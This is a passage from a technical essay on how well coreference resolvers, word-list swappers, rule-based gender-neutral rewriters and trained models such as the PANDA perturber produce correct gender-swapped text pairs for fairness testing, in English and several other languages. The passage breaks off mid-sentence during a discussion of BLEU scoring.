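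The split breaks only one of the 13 links in the text, so the MUC score hardly changes, although the rewriter loses half the chain. The resolver that scores 91 produces a faulty pair, while one of the resolvers scoring in the seventies produces a perfect rewrite. CoNLL F1 averages over everyone in the text, and in many datasets over places and objects as well. A correct rewrite depends on one particular chain, which must include every mention of the person and no mentions of anyone else.

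The contest also gives credit for a mention if the program finds its main word, even if it gets the rest of the phrase wrong. This is fine for pronouns, but in "a 59-year-old female patient" a program can get credit for finding "patient" while missing "female", the word that has to change.

### How accurate the best resolvers are

The table shows the best results on English texts from the 2026 contest, then results on whole books from *BookCoref* (Martinelli, Bonomo and colleagues, 2025).

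| Text | Average length | Best CoNLL F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GUM (mixed genres) | 990 words | 77.4 |
| FantasyCoref (fantasy stories) | 1,610 words | 81.1 |
| LitBank (extracts from novels) | 2,100 words | 85.4 |
| Three books, cut into pieces | up to 1,500 tokens | 82.2 |
| The same books, whole | 76,400 tokens | 67.0 |
| The same books, whole, with off-the-shelf resolvers | 76,400 tokens | 46.6 |

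The best resolvers therefore score around 80 on texts of a few pages, and much lower on books. The whole-book results also fit the pattern of the split chain above. A resolver can get nearly all the individual links right and still split the main characters' mentions across several chains. The system that averaged 67.0 had a MUC of 93.5 but a CEAF-e of 45.3, and the best off-the-shelf system had 79.9 and 7.9.

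Newer evidence suggests that the decline with length is avoidable. Novák and colleagues compared systems on documents where mentions of the same person or thing are increasingly far apart. Two entries used fine-tuned language models with largely the same setup, but only one lost points on the longest-range documents, roughly 15. These documents were long extracts, though, and most were much shorter than a novel. Tong and Wang (2025) also found a large gap between the best systems and people on *NovelCR*, a dataset in which 85% of the English pairs span three or more sentences.

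Language models fine-tuned for coreference resolution have nearly caught up with specialised systems. In the 2026 contest, the best fine-tuned model scored 74.3 and the best specialised system 77.1, averaged over 27 datasets in 19 languages. A year earlier the gap was 13 points. An entry that only prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 with a few worked examples scored 46.2, below the contest's old baseline system at 54.5.

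That last figure probably understates how useful a prompted model would be to a rewriter. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and much stronger ones now exist. It found only 54% of the mentions in the contest, but many of those were things like trains and railway tracks, which a rewriter can ignore. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people checked prompted models' answers by hand. Many of the answers looked right, yet the same models did poorly on the standard benchmarks. This could mean that the models correctly identified who was who but didn't follow the benchmarks' conventions, though hand-checking can also miss errors.

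Human annotators don't agree perfectly either. When Bourgois and Poibeau had parts of the novels in their dataset annotated twice, the two versions agreed with a CoNLL F1 of 86.4. Some of the disagreements were about plurals and other cases with more than one defensible answer. A resolver that scores in the eighties may therefore be closer to human performance than it sounds, but the scores come from different texts and aren't strictly comparable.

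Unlike a contest entry, a rewriter is also told whom to look for. Martinelli and colleagues used this advantage to annotate books automatically, starting from a list of each book's characters. When they searched for the characters' names, 95.6% of the matches were right, but the search found only 18.9% of the mentions. They therefore trained a program to link other names and descriptions to the characters, and used a small language model to confirm or reject each link. Then a resolver added the pronouns and remaining phrases, working through the book in pieces of 1,500 words. If a piece never named a character, the resolver had no linked mention of that character to start from. In one such piece of *Pride and Prejudice*, it failed to link "his sister" to Georgiana Darcy. A second pass over ten pieces at a time fixed this.

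The whole procedure scored 80.5 on the same three books where off-the-shelf resolvers reached at most 46.6. It found 89.8% of the characters' mentions, and 83.2% of the mentions it assigned were right. These two figures are more useful to a rewriter than the F1 because they give a better idea of how many words it would miss and how many it would wrongly change.

### From one mention to a whole chain

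Finding 90% of the mentions sounds good, but the rewrite is only correct if the program finds all of them. Suppose that it handles each mention correctly with probability *p*, and that each mention is independent of the others. The chance of getting two mentions right is then *p* × *p*, and for a chain of *k* mentions:

$$P(\text{whole chain right}) = p^k$$

| Mentions in the chain | *p* = 0.95 | *p* = 0.98 | *p* = 0.99 |
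|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 92% | 96% |
| 10 | 60% | 82% | 90% |
| 30 | 21% | 55% | 74% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 13% | 37% |

Chains of ten mentions are common. Leaving out people and things mentioned only once, the average chain has 4.4 mentions in GUM and 10.8 in LitBank. To get 95% of ten-mention chains completely right, a program would need to be right about 99.5% of the time on each mention. In the three books that Martinelli and colleagues tested on, the average chain has 359 mentions, and a program that was right 99% of the time on each mention would get fewer than 3% of chains that long completely right.

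Two adjustments bring the formula closer to a real rewrite. First, *k* should count only mentions that have to change. "The 38-year-old", "I" and "you" can stay whether or not the resolver finds them. Second, the formula should include gendered mentions of other people, which the program must leave unchanged. If a text has ten mentions of the focal person that must change and six gendered mentions of others, and the program gets each one right 98% of the time, the chance of a correct rewrite is 0.98¹⁶, or 72%.

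The assumption of independence is wrong in practice, because errors come in groups. When the first "her" went to the nurse, it took the second with it. This makes the formula too pessimistic for a given *p*. Imagine 100 texts with ten mentions each, and a program that gets 95% of the mentions right, so that it makes 50 errors. If the errors are independent, about 60 texts come out fully correct. If they come in blocks of five, with each block in a different text, only ten texts are faulty and 90 are correct. Without any assumption about how the errors group together, all one can say is that

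$$1 - k(1-p) \;\le\; P(\text{whole chain right}) \;\le\; p$$

The share of texts with every mention right is lowest when each error falls in a different text, and highest when a program gets each chain either entirely right or entirely wrong. With ten mentions per text and 95% accuracy per mention, that share is between 50% and 95%. This range is too wide to be much help, so a tester who wants to know the share of faulty pairs has to count them.

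Errors also concentrate in certain kinds of text. Suppose half the texts mention one person and have a *p* of 0.99, while the other half mention two women and have a *p* of 0.91. The average *p* is still 0.95, and 65% of ten-mention chains are entirely correct. But that figure is 90% for texts with one person and 39% for texts with two women, so most of the faulty pairs come from texts with two women.

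Names may also matter. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* cites work from 2019 showing that resolvers trained on OntoNotes, the most widely used dataset, perform poorly on names that weren't in their training data. If those names are more common in some groups than in others, resolvers will make more errors on those groups.

### BiasFinder keeps only the easy texts

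Unreliable resolvers can be used only where they are unlikely to go wrong. BiasFinder (Asyrofi et al., 2021) takes this approach when it turns real film reviews and tweets into tests for sentiment classifiers. One of its examples is a review of *Never Been Kissed* that says "Drew Barrymore is excellent again, she plays her part well".

Given the sentence "Drew Barrymore is excellent again, she plays her part well", BiasFinder first runs the coreference resolver NeuralCoref, which returns the list "Drew Barrymore, she, her". A second tool identifies "Drew Barrymore" as a person's name. BiasFinder then replaces each mention with a placeholder, which gives "〈name〉 is excellent again, 〈she/he〉 plays 〈her/his〉 part well". If a mention is a longer phrase, such as "that guy from *Blade Runner*", BiasFinder replaces only the main noun. Finally, it fills the template with 30 common American women's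 names and 30 men's names, adjusting the pronouns to match.

Before making a template, BiasFinder checks the resolver's output and discards the text unless it meets two conditions:

- Exactly one of the resolver's lists refers to a person.
- Every mention in that list is a personal name, a gendered pronoun or a phrase with a gendered noun.

Asyrofi and colleagues say they filter texts this way because resolvers have limitations, and give the example of one that splits a single person's mentions into two lists. The filter catches that error because the person looks like two people, so the program discards the text. It can't catch a resolver putting two people in one list, because they then look like one person. It probably also misses pronouns that the resolver leaves out of every list. The *Blade Runner* review passed the filter even though it also mentions a "manic loony" and some "bad guys",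 apparently because each comes up only once.

The filter discards most texts that mention several people. It would reject the texts about Mrs. Reed and the nurse, Mrs. Carter and her daughter, and Queen Victoria and Albert. The second condition also excludes any text that calls the person "the patient" or "the star", because neither phrase contains a name or a gendered word. BiasFinder made 3,015 gender templates from a collection of 50,000 film reviews. That is 6% of the collection, or 12% if it used only the half that Asyrofi and colleagues had set aside for testing. A classifier that does well on the texts that remain could still treat men and women differently in the discarded ones.

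The surviving texts read fairly well. Two native English speakers rated random samples of 384 texts from BiasFinder and 384 from MT-NLP, another automatic test generator, without knowing which tool had produced each text. On a scale from 1 to 3, BiasFinder averaged 2.61 and MT-NLP 2.03. The raters agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One rater gave BiasFinder an average of 2.32 and the other 2.89, a gap about as large as the one between the tools. But each rater preferred BiasFinder by a similar margin, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

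Testers also need more than fluent text. The raters judged whether the changed words fitted with each other and with the rest of the text, so they would notice a man called "she" but not the incomplete swap of Mrs. Reed.

### Why BiasFinder's count does not measure bias

Asyrofi and colleagues judge BiasFinder mainly by how many "bias-uncovering test cases" it finds. In each one, the classifier gives different labels to a male and a female version of the same template. Across five classifiers trained on film reviews, BiasFinder found 42,349, compared with 22,942 for the Equity Evaluation Corpus and 4,530 for MT-NLP.

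These numbers depend heavily on the lists of names. With 30 names for each gender, each template yields 30 × 30 = 900 pairs. The 7,723 cases found for one of the classifiers, BERT, could therefore have come from as few as nine of the 3,015 templates.

A template can also produce hundreds of cases when the classifier has no preference for either gender. If a classifier calls a review negative for 15 of the 30 men's names and 15 of the 30 women's, and positive for the rest, it treats the two genders identically, but 450 of the 900 pairs get different labels. A single man's name with an unusual label produces 30 cases, one for each woman's name. One published gender case pairs "Benedetto" with "Elaisha", names that differ in more than gender. The review calls the film "a piece of crap" and then gives it a score of 10, so the classifier may have been close to undecided anyway.

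BiasFinder found nearly twice as many pairs that got different labels as the Equity Evaluation Corpus did, but they were a far smaller share of its possible pairs. The corpus had 140 templates with 60 versions each, which makes 126,000 pairs per classifier, and about 3.6% of them got different labels. BiasFinder's 3,015 templates had 51 versions each on average. If half of each template's versions were male, that makes at least 1.9 million pairs per classifier, of which less than 0.5% got different labels. For classifiers trained on tweets, however, BiasFinder had both the higher count and the higher share. A better measure would give each template equal weight and report how often the male versions did worse than the female ones, and by how much.

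### What newer pipelines do

Recent programs that rewrite text on a large scale often don't work out which words refer to the same person. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) changed the pronouns in a language model's training documents to see whether this would reduce its gender stereotypes about professions. If a document mentioned a stereotypically male profession, their program changed every male pronoun in the document to a female one, and it did the reverse for stereotypically female professions. They state that they did not check whether the pronoun and the profession referred to the same person. They used a grammatical parser only to choose between forms such as "her" and "hers".

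This worked for their purpose, since the retrained models showed less bias. The experiment was about which words occur together, so it mattered less whom each "he" referred to. In a fairness test, the same program would seriously damage the text because it changes pronouns in one direction only. "He asked her to wait" becomes "she asked her to wait", and a reader can no longer tell the two people apart by gender.

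Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, also prepare training data. They swap gendered words using a list, then ask Llama 3 8B to rephrase each result with more context. They use the model they want to train to estimate how uncertain each sentence's meaning is, and discard the most uncertain sentences, for example the worst 30%. They don't describe a step for working out whom a word refers to. The rephrasing could hide a mistake, because a language model given a sentence with the wrong pronoun may write a sensible context around it.

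A language model that does the swap itself, as in the triage comparison described earlier, has to work out which words refer to which person as it writes, and it produces no list of mentions for a tester to inspect. These problems matter little for texts with only one gendered person, because a program can rewrite them without a resolver. BiasFinder's filter keeps mostly such texts, so BiasFinder mostly uses its resolver on texts that a simpler program could have handled.

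## Choosing the right word forms

After a program has found exactly the words that refer to Mrs. Carter, the patient in the triage note, it still has to choose a replacement for each one. In "Her spouse drove her here", the first "her" must become "his" and the second "him", although both refer to Mrs. Carter.

### One word, two replacements

English pronouns change form with their role in the sentence:

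| Role | Woman | Man | Singular "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | she | he | they |
| Object | her | him | them |
| Before a noun | her | his | their |
| On its own ("it was …") | hers | his | theirs |
| Reflexive | herself | himself | themself or themselves |

"Her" appears in two rows of the female column, so it can become "him" or "his". "His" likewise appears in two rows of the male column and can become "her" or "hers". Every other swap between the two columns has only one possible result.

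No single replacement for "her" works in every sentence, as Qian and colleagues show with the example "unfortunately for her, I recently changed her schedule". If "her" always becomes "him", the sentence ends with "changed him schedule". If it always becomes "his", the sentence begins with "unfortunately for his". They found the first error in the output of AugLy, a library for altering text, which turned "kiss her friends cheek" into "kiss him friends cheek".

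The usual solution is a *part-of-speech tagger*, a program that labels each word with its grammatical type. It labels "her" differently in "for her" and "her schedule", and the label determines whether to replace it with "him" or "his". "His" is harder to replace. *NeuTral Rewriter* (Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov, 2021) found that its tagger labelled "his" identically in "his book" and "the book is his". The system also needed a *dependency parser*, which identifies the grammatical links between words. "His" attaches to "book" in "his book", but has no following noun to attach to in "the book is his".

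Looking only at the neighbouring words takes less effort, but they don't always show which form is correct. "Her" should become "him" in "The agency found her work in Leeds" but "his" in "The agency found her work disappointing", although the words on either side are the same.

Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *They, Them, Theirs*, describe a program that rewrites gendered sentences with "they". When more than one pronoun is possible, it writes out the sentence with each and keeps the version that GPT-2, a model from 2019, rates as most probable. The program made more mistakes on sentences about women, partly because GPT-2 was unreliable for choosing between "their" and "them" to replace "her". A program can also give the options to a newer model as a multiple-choice question.

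The same imbalance should affect swaps between women and men. Most texts about a woman contain "her", which can become either "him" or "his". In texts about a man, the only ambiguous pronoun is "his", which can become "her" or "hers", but "hers" is so rare that a program could always use "her" and seldom be wrong. So a simple program will probably produce more faulty pairs when it turns women into men than the reverse.

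### Swapping with a word list

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, a recent paper, uses a rule-based swap to train a model to give equally good answers to both versions of a prompt. A program called τ changes the gender or race in the model's answers, so that an answer written for a woman can be scored as if it were written for a man.

For gender, τ swaps pronouns, nouns and titles using a fixed list, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father". For race, it swaps "black" and "white". It makes all the replacements in a single pass, so "men and women" becomes "women and men". A program that first changed "men" to "women" and then "women" to "men" would produce "men and men".

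For ambiguous pronouns, τ checks the neighbouring words. By default, it turns "her" into "his". It chooses "him" only if a verb like "gave" comes right before the pronoun or a word like "tomorrow" comes right after it. This correctly turns "I gave her the report, and her manager approved it" into "I gave him the report, and his manager approved it". Taken literally, though, the rule would turn "She gave her number to the nurse" into "He gave him number to the nurse".

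Some text is off limits. τ leaves quotations, computer code, web addresses and email addresses alone, along with protected phrases such as "White House".

According to the paper, applying τ twice restores the original text:

$$\tau(\tau(y)) = y$$

Swapping twice can restore the original text only if every title and noun on the list has exactly one partner. τ pairs "Mr." with "Ms.", which leaves no partner for "Mrs." If "Mrs." also became "Mr.", the second swap would return "Ms." But if τ leaves "Mrs." unchanged, Mrs. Reed keeps her title while her pronouns become male. Getting the original back also doesn't prove that the first swap was correct. If it wrongly turns "She gave her number" into "He gave him number", the second swap still restores the original.

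The paper acknowledges that τ does not change names, changes words about everyone in the text, and can get rare constructions wrong. In a note about Ms. Denise Carter, it would change her name to "Mr. Denise Carter" and her daughter to a son. A language model could avoid these problems, but τ has to run on every answer the model writes during training. Calling another model each time would take a lot of compute and could introduce demographic changes of its own. These are good reasons to use τ in training, but they matter much less to a tester who needs a thousand rewrites once. The paper also used a language model, Kimi K2.5, to write its pairs of prompts.

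Testers still use plain word lists. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) used 192 word pairs to change the gendered language in 600 student essays, then compared the feedback that six language models gave on each version. They checked every replacement by hand for grammar and coherence, but one of their published examples still turns a boy who loves the "Seagoing Cowboys" into a girl who loves the "Seagoing Cowgirls". The Seagoing Cowboys were a real group, so the second essay is about a group that never existed.

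By their main measure, the feedback from all six models changed significantly when male words became female, but not when female words became male. This could be gender bias, but it could also be partly due to the word list, if replacements like "cowgirls" make an essay odder than replacements in the other direction. To find out, one would have to compare the quality of the rewrites in the two directions.

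### Singular "they"

Some tests compare a woman or a man with a non-binary person, or with someone whose gender the text doesn't reveal. The rewrite then usually needs singular "they", which takes plural verb forms, so "she works" becomes "they work" and "he was" becomes "they were". "He's" becomes "they're" when it means "he is" and "they've" when it means "he has".

A list of phrases such as "he is" and "they are" will not catch every verb, because other words can come between the pronoun and the verb. Qian and colleagues give the example "he already is thinking", which a simple program turns into "they already is thinking". Changing every verb in the sentence would also cause errors. In an example from Sun and colleagues, "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up", "grows" must become "grow", but "is" must stay because its subject is "dream".

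Even a grammatically perfect rewrite can lose information, since "they" can mean one person or several. Here is the text about Mrs. Reed with a gender-neutral title:

> Mx. Reed told the nurse that their son would drive them home. The nurse said she would call him.

The son might now belong to both Mx. Reed and the nurse, and he might be driving both of them home. Neither reading was possible in the original. Qian and colleagues found similar cases in their data. In one, a character has a dagger "pressed against their throat", and only the singular "throat" shows that "their" refers to one person.

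Language models are good, though not perfect, at working out which meaning of "they" a writer intends. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people and models to classify uses of "they" in 174 Reddit comments as plural, singular for a specific person, or generic (as in "any expert worth their salt"). The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time. A majority vote of the human annotators with a background in English or linguistics was right 86.2% of the time, although one student scored 95.7%.

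Kimi K3 did significantly worse on "they" for a specific person than on plural "they", while people did about equally well on both. Hartmann estimates that the model would reach 98.6% on ordinary text, because most uses of "they" there are plural. In a fairness test rewritten with singular "they", every text contains the kind on which the model does worst.

If an answer changes when "she" becomes "they", the model may be treating non-binary people differently, or it may have read "they" as more than one person. A tester could get some idea of which happened by also asking the model how many people the text describes.

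### Gender-neutral rewriters

In 2021, two groups built programs that rewrite English sentences to use singular "they". Sun and colleagues combined a word list, a dependency parser to find the verbs that go with "he" or "she", and GPT-2 to choose replacements for ambiguous pronouns. Vanmassenhove and colleagues used a tagger and parser to choose the pronouns, then a grammar checker to correct the verbs. Each group also trained a neural network on millions of sentences its program had rewritten, so that the network could do the whole task in one step.

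Both groups measured success by *word error rate*, which compares the output with a correct rewrite:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{words replaced} + \text{words missing} + \text{words added}}{\text{words in the correct rewrite}}$$

| Test sentences | Unchanged text | Rules | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun: 500 from five sources, such as news and jokes | 12.40% | 0.63% | 0.99% |
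| Vanmassenhove: 500 from Reddit | 11.02% | 0.52% | 0.02% |
| Vanmassenhove: 500 from film subtitles | 14.09% | 0.45% | 0.18% |
| Vanmassenhove: 3,167 artificial sentences | 8.76% | 0.06% | 0.00% |

The first column shows how much needed changing. Sun's rules reduced the error rate from 12.40% to 0.63%, removing about 95% of the errors. But most words can stay as they are, so low error rates are easier to reach than they look. At 0.63%, a 300-word letter would contain about two errors, and one is enough to make a faulty pair.

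Many of the errors involved verbs. Sun's rules turned "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark" into "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark", because the parser did not connect "dances" with "she". Sun's neural network got this sentence right, even though it had learned from the rules' output. Vanmassenhove's network also avoided many of the errors made by the system it had learned from. Overall, though, Sun's network did slightly worse than the rules, largely because it mishandled emojis, symbols and spaces.

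Vanmassenhove's rules made 43 errors on the Reddit sentences, and 11 of them were corrections by the grammar checker that had nothing to do with gender, such as changing "cause" to "because". These corrections are harmless if the goal is readable text, but in a fairness test they give one version better grammar than the other, and a model that grades essays or job applications might well reward that.

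Neither program can make a one-person swap in a text about several people. Sun and colleagues restricted theirs to sentences about one person. Vanmassenhove's program works one sentence at a time and cannot target a particular person's pronouns.

Lund, Omelianchuk and Samokhin (2023) came closer in *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation*. Their program first runs a coreference resolver, then changes the pronouns in a chain only if the chain also contains a singular noun or name, so that "they" clearly means one person. A parser then finds the verbs that go with each pronoun, and another tool puts those verbs in the right form. The program uses the reflexive "themself" because "themselves" sounds more plural.

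They used these rewrites to test three grammar correctors. The correctors scored 6.2 to 9.5 points lower on texts with singular "they" than on the originals, but swapping male and female words changed the scores by less than one point. Some unwanted corrections changed the person's gender, for example by turning "I asked Alex their phone number" into "I asked Alex his phone number". A tester who runs a grammar checker over these rewrites should therefore review its changes.

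For large language models, pronouns are no longer the main difficulty in English. *ProText* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in April 2025 by having them rewrite texts in a different style, for example to make them funnier. The models changed a person's gender in under 5% of cases where the text used gendered pronouns, and most often where it used titles or kinship terms, such as "Mrs." or "husband". They also sometimes replaced "they" with "he" or "she", following gender stereotypes. The models weren't asked to change anyone's gender, so these rates don't show how well they would swap genders deliberately. But the results suggest that testers should check titles and kinship terms first.

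### When adjectives and verbs agree too

In many languages, changing a person's gender also changes the words that describe the person. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, give this Spanish example, which means "The German engineer is very skilled":

> El ingeniero alemán es muy experto.
>
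> La ingeniera alemana es muy experta.

The English sentence would not change at all. In Spanish, four of the six words change. Hebrew also marks gender on verbs.

Spanish is easier than English in one way because it uses "su" for both "his" and "her" before a singular noun. "Her son" and "his son" are both "su hijo", so a program that changed Mrs. Reed to Mr. Reed could leave "su hijo" alone, though a reader might still be unsure whose son is meant.

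Zmigrod and colleagues' method has four steps:

1. **Analyse the sentence.** For each word, the program records the dictionary form, part of speech and grammatical features such as "masculine, singular". It also builds a *dependency tree*, which links each word to the word it depends on and labels the link. For example, an adjective is linked to the noun it describes.
2. **Change one noun.** The program switches "ingeniero" from masculine to feminine.
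3. **Work out what else must change.** A probabilistic model chooses the most likely features for all the other words.
4. **Produce the new forms.** A separate model turns "experto" plus "feminine, singular" into "experta".

The third step is the new part. The model gives each possible set of features *m* for the whole sentence a probability:

$$P(m \mid T, p) \propto \prod_{(i,j,\ell)\in T} \phi_i(m_i)\,\psi(m_i, m_j \mid p_i, p_j, \ell)$$

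*T* is the tree, *p* stands for the parts of speech, and each (*i*, *j*, *ℓ*) is a link with label *ℓ* between words *i* and *j*. The score *ψ* measures how well the features of two linked words fit together. It is high for a feminine adjective attached to a feminine noun, and low if one of them is masculine. The program learns these scores from ordinary sentences that linguists have analysed, so it needs no examples of correct rewrites.

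The score *φ* discourages unnecessary changes. It equals *α*, a number greater than 1, if a word keeps its original features, and 1 if it doesn't. Zmigrod and colleagues set log *α* to 1, which makes *α* about 2.7.

The two scores might combine as follows after "ingeniero" becomes "ingeniera". The values for *ψ* are made up. The first word comes from "el ingeniero experto" ("the skilled engineer") and the second from "un ingeniero y escritor" ("an engineer and writer").

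| Word | Score if it stays masculine | Score if it becomes feminine | Chance of changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| experto | 2.7 × 0.5 = 1.35 | 1 × 10 = 10 | 88% |
| escritor | 2.7 × 1 = 2.7 | 1 × 1.2 = 1.2 | 31% |

When a Spanish sentence about a male engineer is changed to describe a woman, "experto" becomes "experta" because an adjective has to agree with its noun. Two nouns joined by "and" don't have to agree, because they often refer to different people, as in "the king and the queen". So "escritor" stays masculine, and the new sentence describes a female engineer who is a male writer.

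Zmigrod and colleagues report this failure. They explain that their model has no coreference information, so it can't link both nouns to the same person. Adding that information would create loops in the tree, and their efficient method for finding the most likely features would no longer give exact answers. A tester with the person's coreference chain might avoid the failure by changing every noun in the chain in step 2.

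They tested the method on 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences that native speakers had rewritten. They compared it with fixed rules, such as making adjectives and articles agree with their nouns. The table leaves out the noun that the program was told to change. Precision and recall here refer to changes, so recall is the share of necessary changes that the program made.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct word forms |
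|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, fixed rules | 97.0% | 51.5% | 67.2% | 86.3% |
| Spanish, model | 92.7% | 74.0% | 82.3% | 89.5% |
| Hebrew, fixed rules | 89.0% | 40.1% | 55.3% | 83.6% |
| Hebrew, model | 87.1% | 62.4% | 72.7% | 86.8% |

The last column looks good mostly because it includes words that didn't need to change. Recall matters more to a tester because each missed change leaves the swap incomplete. In Spanish, if a sentence needs three changes besides the noun and the program makes each one independently with a probability of 74%, it will make all three only 41% of the time. The figure for Hebrew is 24%.

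The method was still useful for its original purpose of making training data. Language models trained on the rewritten sentences showed about 2.5 times less gender stereotyping, averaged over four languages, and were no less grammatical. Training can still work when many sentences have a wrong word ending, but each such sentence creates a faulty pair in a fairness test.

### Arabic

Arabic words change gender in several ways. *User-Centric Gender Rewriting* (Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor, 2022) lists new endings ("amir", prince, becomes "amira", princess), new vowel patterns ("ahmar", red, becomes "hamra") and different words for pairs such as brother and sister. Arabic also attaches pronouns to the ends of words, and these pronouns can have their own gender. "Your prince" is "amirukum" when speaking to several men and "amirukunna" when speaking to several women.

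One word can therefore refer to two people. To change the gender of the listeners, a program must change the ending of "amirukum" and keep the part that means "prince". Alhafni and colleagues handle this by labelling the two parts of each word separately. But Arabic writing usually omits short vowels, so some gender differences are not visible in text. "You played" is pronounced differently for a man and a woman but is normally written the same way.

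Their program first uses a language model to label the gender of each word and of any attached pronoun. It then generates alternatives for the words that must change and chooses the alternative that best fits the sentence. It scored 88.4 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall but gives more weight to precision. They took this approach partly because of the errors made by an earlier system, a neural network that rewrote the whole sentence at once. 68% of those errors came from leaving gendered words unchanged.

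The program changes the gender of only the speaker and the listener. *The Shared Task on Gender Rewriting* (2022), a competition on the same problem, also asks for four versions of each sentence, one for each combination of male or female speaker and listener. Changing only these two people would suit a test of whether a chatbot treats its users differently. But the focal person in a medical note or a reference letter is usually someone the text describes. *The User-Aware Arabic Gender Rewriter* (2022), an online version of the program, leaves such people to future work.

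Word lists are impractical for Arabic. In *YallaMorph*, Reda, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) calculate that the 9,333 verbs in their dictionary could have up to 2.2 million forms, or 754 million with attached words and pronouns (about 81,000 per verb). They gave language models a word and a description of the form they wanted, such as the single Arabic word for "and they write it". Across more than 600,000 such items, even strong models struggled, especially with attached pronouns and rare forms. The benchmark deliberately includes many uncommon words, so the models would probably do better on ordinary text. But attached pronouns are common in ordinary Arabic, and a gender swap often has to change them.

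### Italian and French

In Italian, the correct form isn't always clear. *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* (2024), a set of tasks for language models, includes the phrase "il professore ordinario Maria Rossi", which uses masculine grammar for a female full professor. The task treats this as a mismatch to detect, but some Italians write that way. If a tester changes Mario Rossi to Maria Rossi, a title left in the masculine could be an incomplete swap or could reflect real usage. The tester should choose one convention in advance and use it throughout, because a model might respond differently to "il professore" and "la professoressa" even when both refer to the same woman.

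*GFG* also tests whether models can replace gendered wording with neutral alternatives, such as the new form "lə professorə". *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) found that Minerva-7B, a small model trained from scratch in Italian, mostly left masculine forms unchanged. Model size seemed to matter more than whether training focused on Italian. All the models the paper compared on this point were much smaller than today's best, so their failures are weak evidence of what a tester could achieve now.

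*GeNRe* (2025) makes French text neutral by replacing masculine plurals with collective nouns, for example "the army" instead of "the soldiers". Its hand-written rules did slightly better than two neural networks trained for the task, which had word error rates of about 5.4% and 5.5%. Claude 3 Opus, a general language model from 2024, also did better than the two networks when given a dictionary of collective nouns. But collective nouns work only for groups, and a fairness test usually has to rewrite references to one person.

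## Having a trained model do the rewriting

A developer can train a neural network on texts that people have rewritten by hand, so that it learns to find the mentions and change them in one step, without needing written rules for every pronoun, verb and noun. Qian and colleagues did this in 2022. Their collection of human rewrites, PANDA, contains 98,583 pairs of English texts, including the Queen Victoria passage. About 70% of the rewrites change gender, and the rest are split evenly between race and age.

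### How people made the examples

The texts come from novels, film reviews, Wikipedia and older datasets for testing language models. A program first selected texts that probably mentioned people, using a list of 785 demographic words and a tool that recognises names. Then 524 crowdworkers did the rest in three stages, with a different worker at each stage:

1. One worker marks every word that shows someone's gender, race or age.
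2. Another worker records which group each marked word indicates, such as "woman" for "she".
3. A third worker sees the text with one marked word highlighted, along with a new group, and rewrites the text to match while changing as little as possible.

In the sample task for stage 3, the worker gets a sentence about King James, his second wife and their daughter, and has to change "king" and all references to the king from man to woman, including names if appropriate. The wife and daughter should stay as they are.

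Qian and colleagues say that stage 2 helps with coreference, because people are better than programs at seeing which words refer to the same person. But the worker at that stage only chooses a group for each word. In the text about Mrs. Reed and the nurse, both uses of "her" and the later "she" would get the label "woman", which doesn't show which woman each pronoun refers to. PANDA therefore records which words refer to whom only through the rewrites. If the third worker changed a pronoun, it presumably refers to the focal person; otherwise it refers to somebody else, or the worker missed it.

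### The perturber

Qian and colleagues used PANDA to train a model called the *perturber*. They started from BART, a language model with 406 million parameters, which is small by today's standards. The perturber takes a text, a word from it and a target group, and outputs the whole text with the change made.

For the Victoria passage, the perturber was given the word "her" and the target "man". "Her" appears eight times there, seven times for Victoria and once for her mother. The perturber changed only the seven that refer to Victoria, along with the name, the title and the other pronouns. It has no separate coreference resolver, so it must have learned to do this from the examples.

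Meta's *The Perturber*, the documentation for the public version of the model, gives another example. In the original sentence, Alice was "a doting mother, loving girlfriend and talented actress" to her girlfriend Jen. With Alice as the focal person and "man" as the target, the perturber turns her into Alan, a father and an actor, and correctly leaves Jen as a girlfriend. But it makes Alan a "loving partner" instead of a "loving boyfriend", replacing a gendered word with a neutral one.

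One weakness is that the tester specifies the focal person by entering a word without its position. If a text calls two women "she" and the tester enters "she", the input doesn't specify which woman the perturber should change. Entering a name avoids this, but many notes and letters call the person only "the patient" or "she".

The perturber also corrects spelling and capitalisation. In the Victoria passage it changed the British "sympathised" to "sympathized", as the human rewriter had done, and in another text it capitalised "i" and "march". These corrections cause the same problem as the grammar checker in Vanmassenhove's rules, because they improve only one version of the text.

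The perturber that testers can download is also slightly different from the one Qian and colleagues evaluated. Meta trained the public version separately, with the same settings but different software.

### Why matching a human rewrite proves little

Qian and colleagues compared the perturber with AugLy and TextFlint, two rule-based tools, by measuring how closely each one's output matched a human rewrite of the same text:

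| | BLEU | ROUGE-2 | Average word edits needed to match the human rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturber | 86.7 | 90.9 | 5.20 |
| AugLy | 80.6 | 87.2 | 7.88 |
| TextFlint | 72.3 | 78.3 | 9.25 |

BLEU measures how many of the output's one- to four-word sequences also occur in the human rewrite, on a scale from 0 to 100. ROUGE-2 is a similar score for pairs of neighbouring words.

The perturber wins on every measure, but none of them shows whether it changed the whole coreference chain. As with word error rate, even a program that does nothing gets a fairly good result. And the measures treat a missed pronoun like any other difference. Suppose a person has turned a 100-word text about Queen Victoria into one about King Victor, and the new version names him four times. One program produces the same text but leaves a single "her" that should be "his". Another makes no mistakes but calls him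 King Jacob, which Qian and colleagues consider equally acceptable. If the differing words are well spaced, the standard BLEU formula gives these scores:

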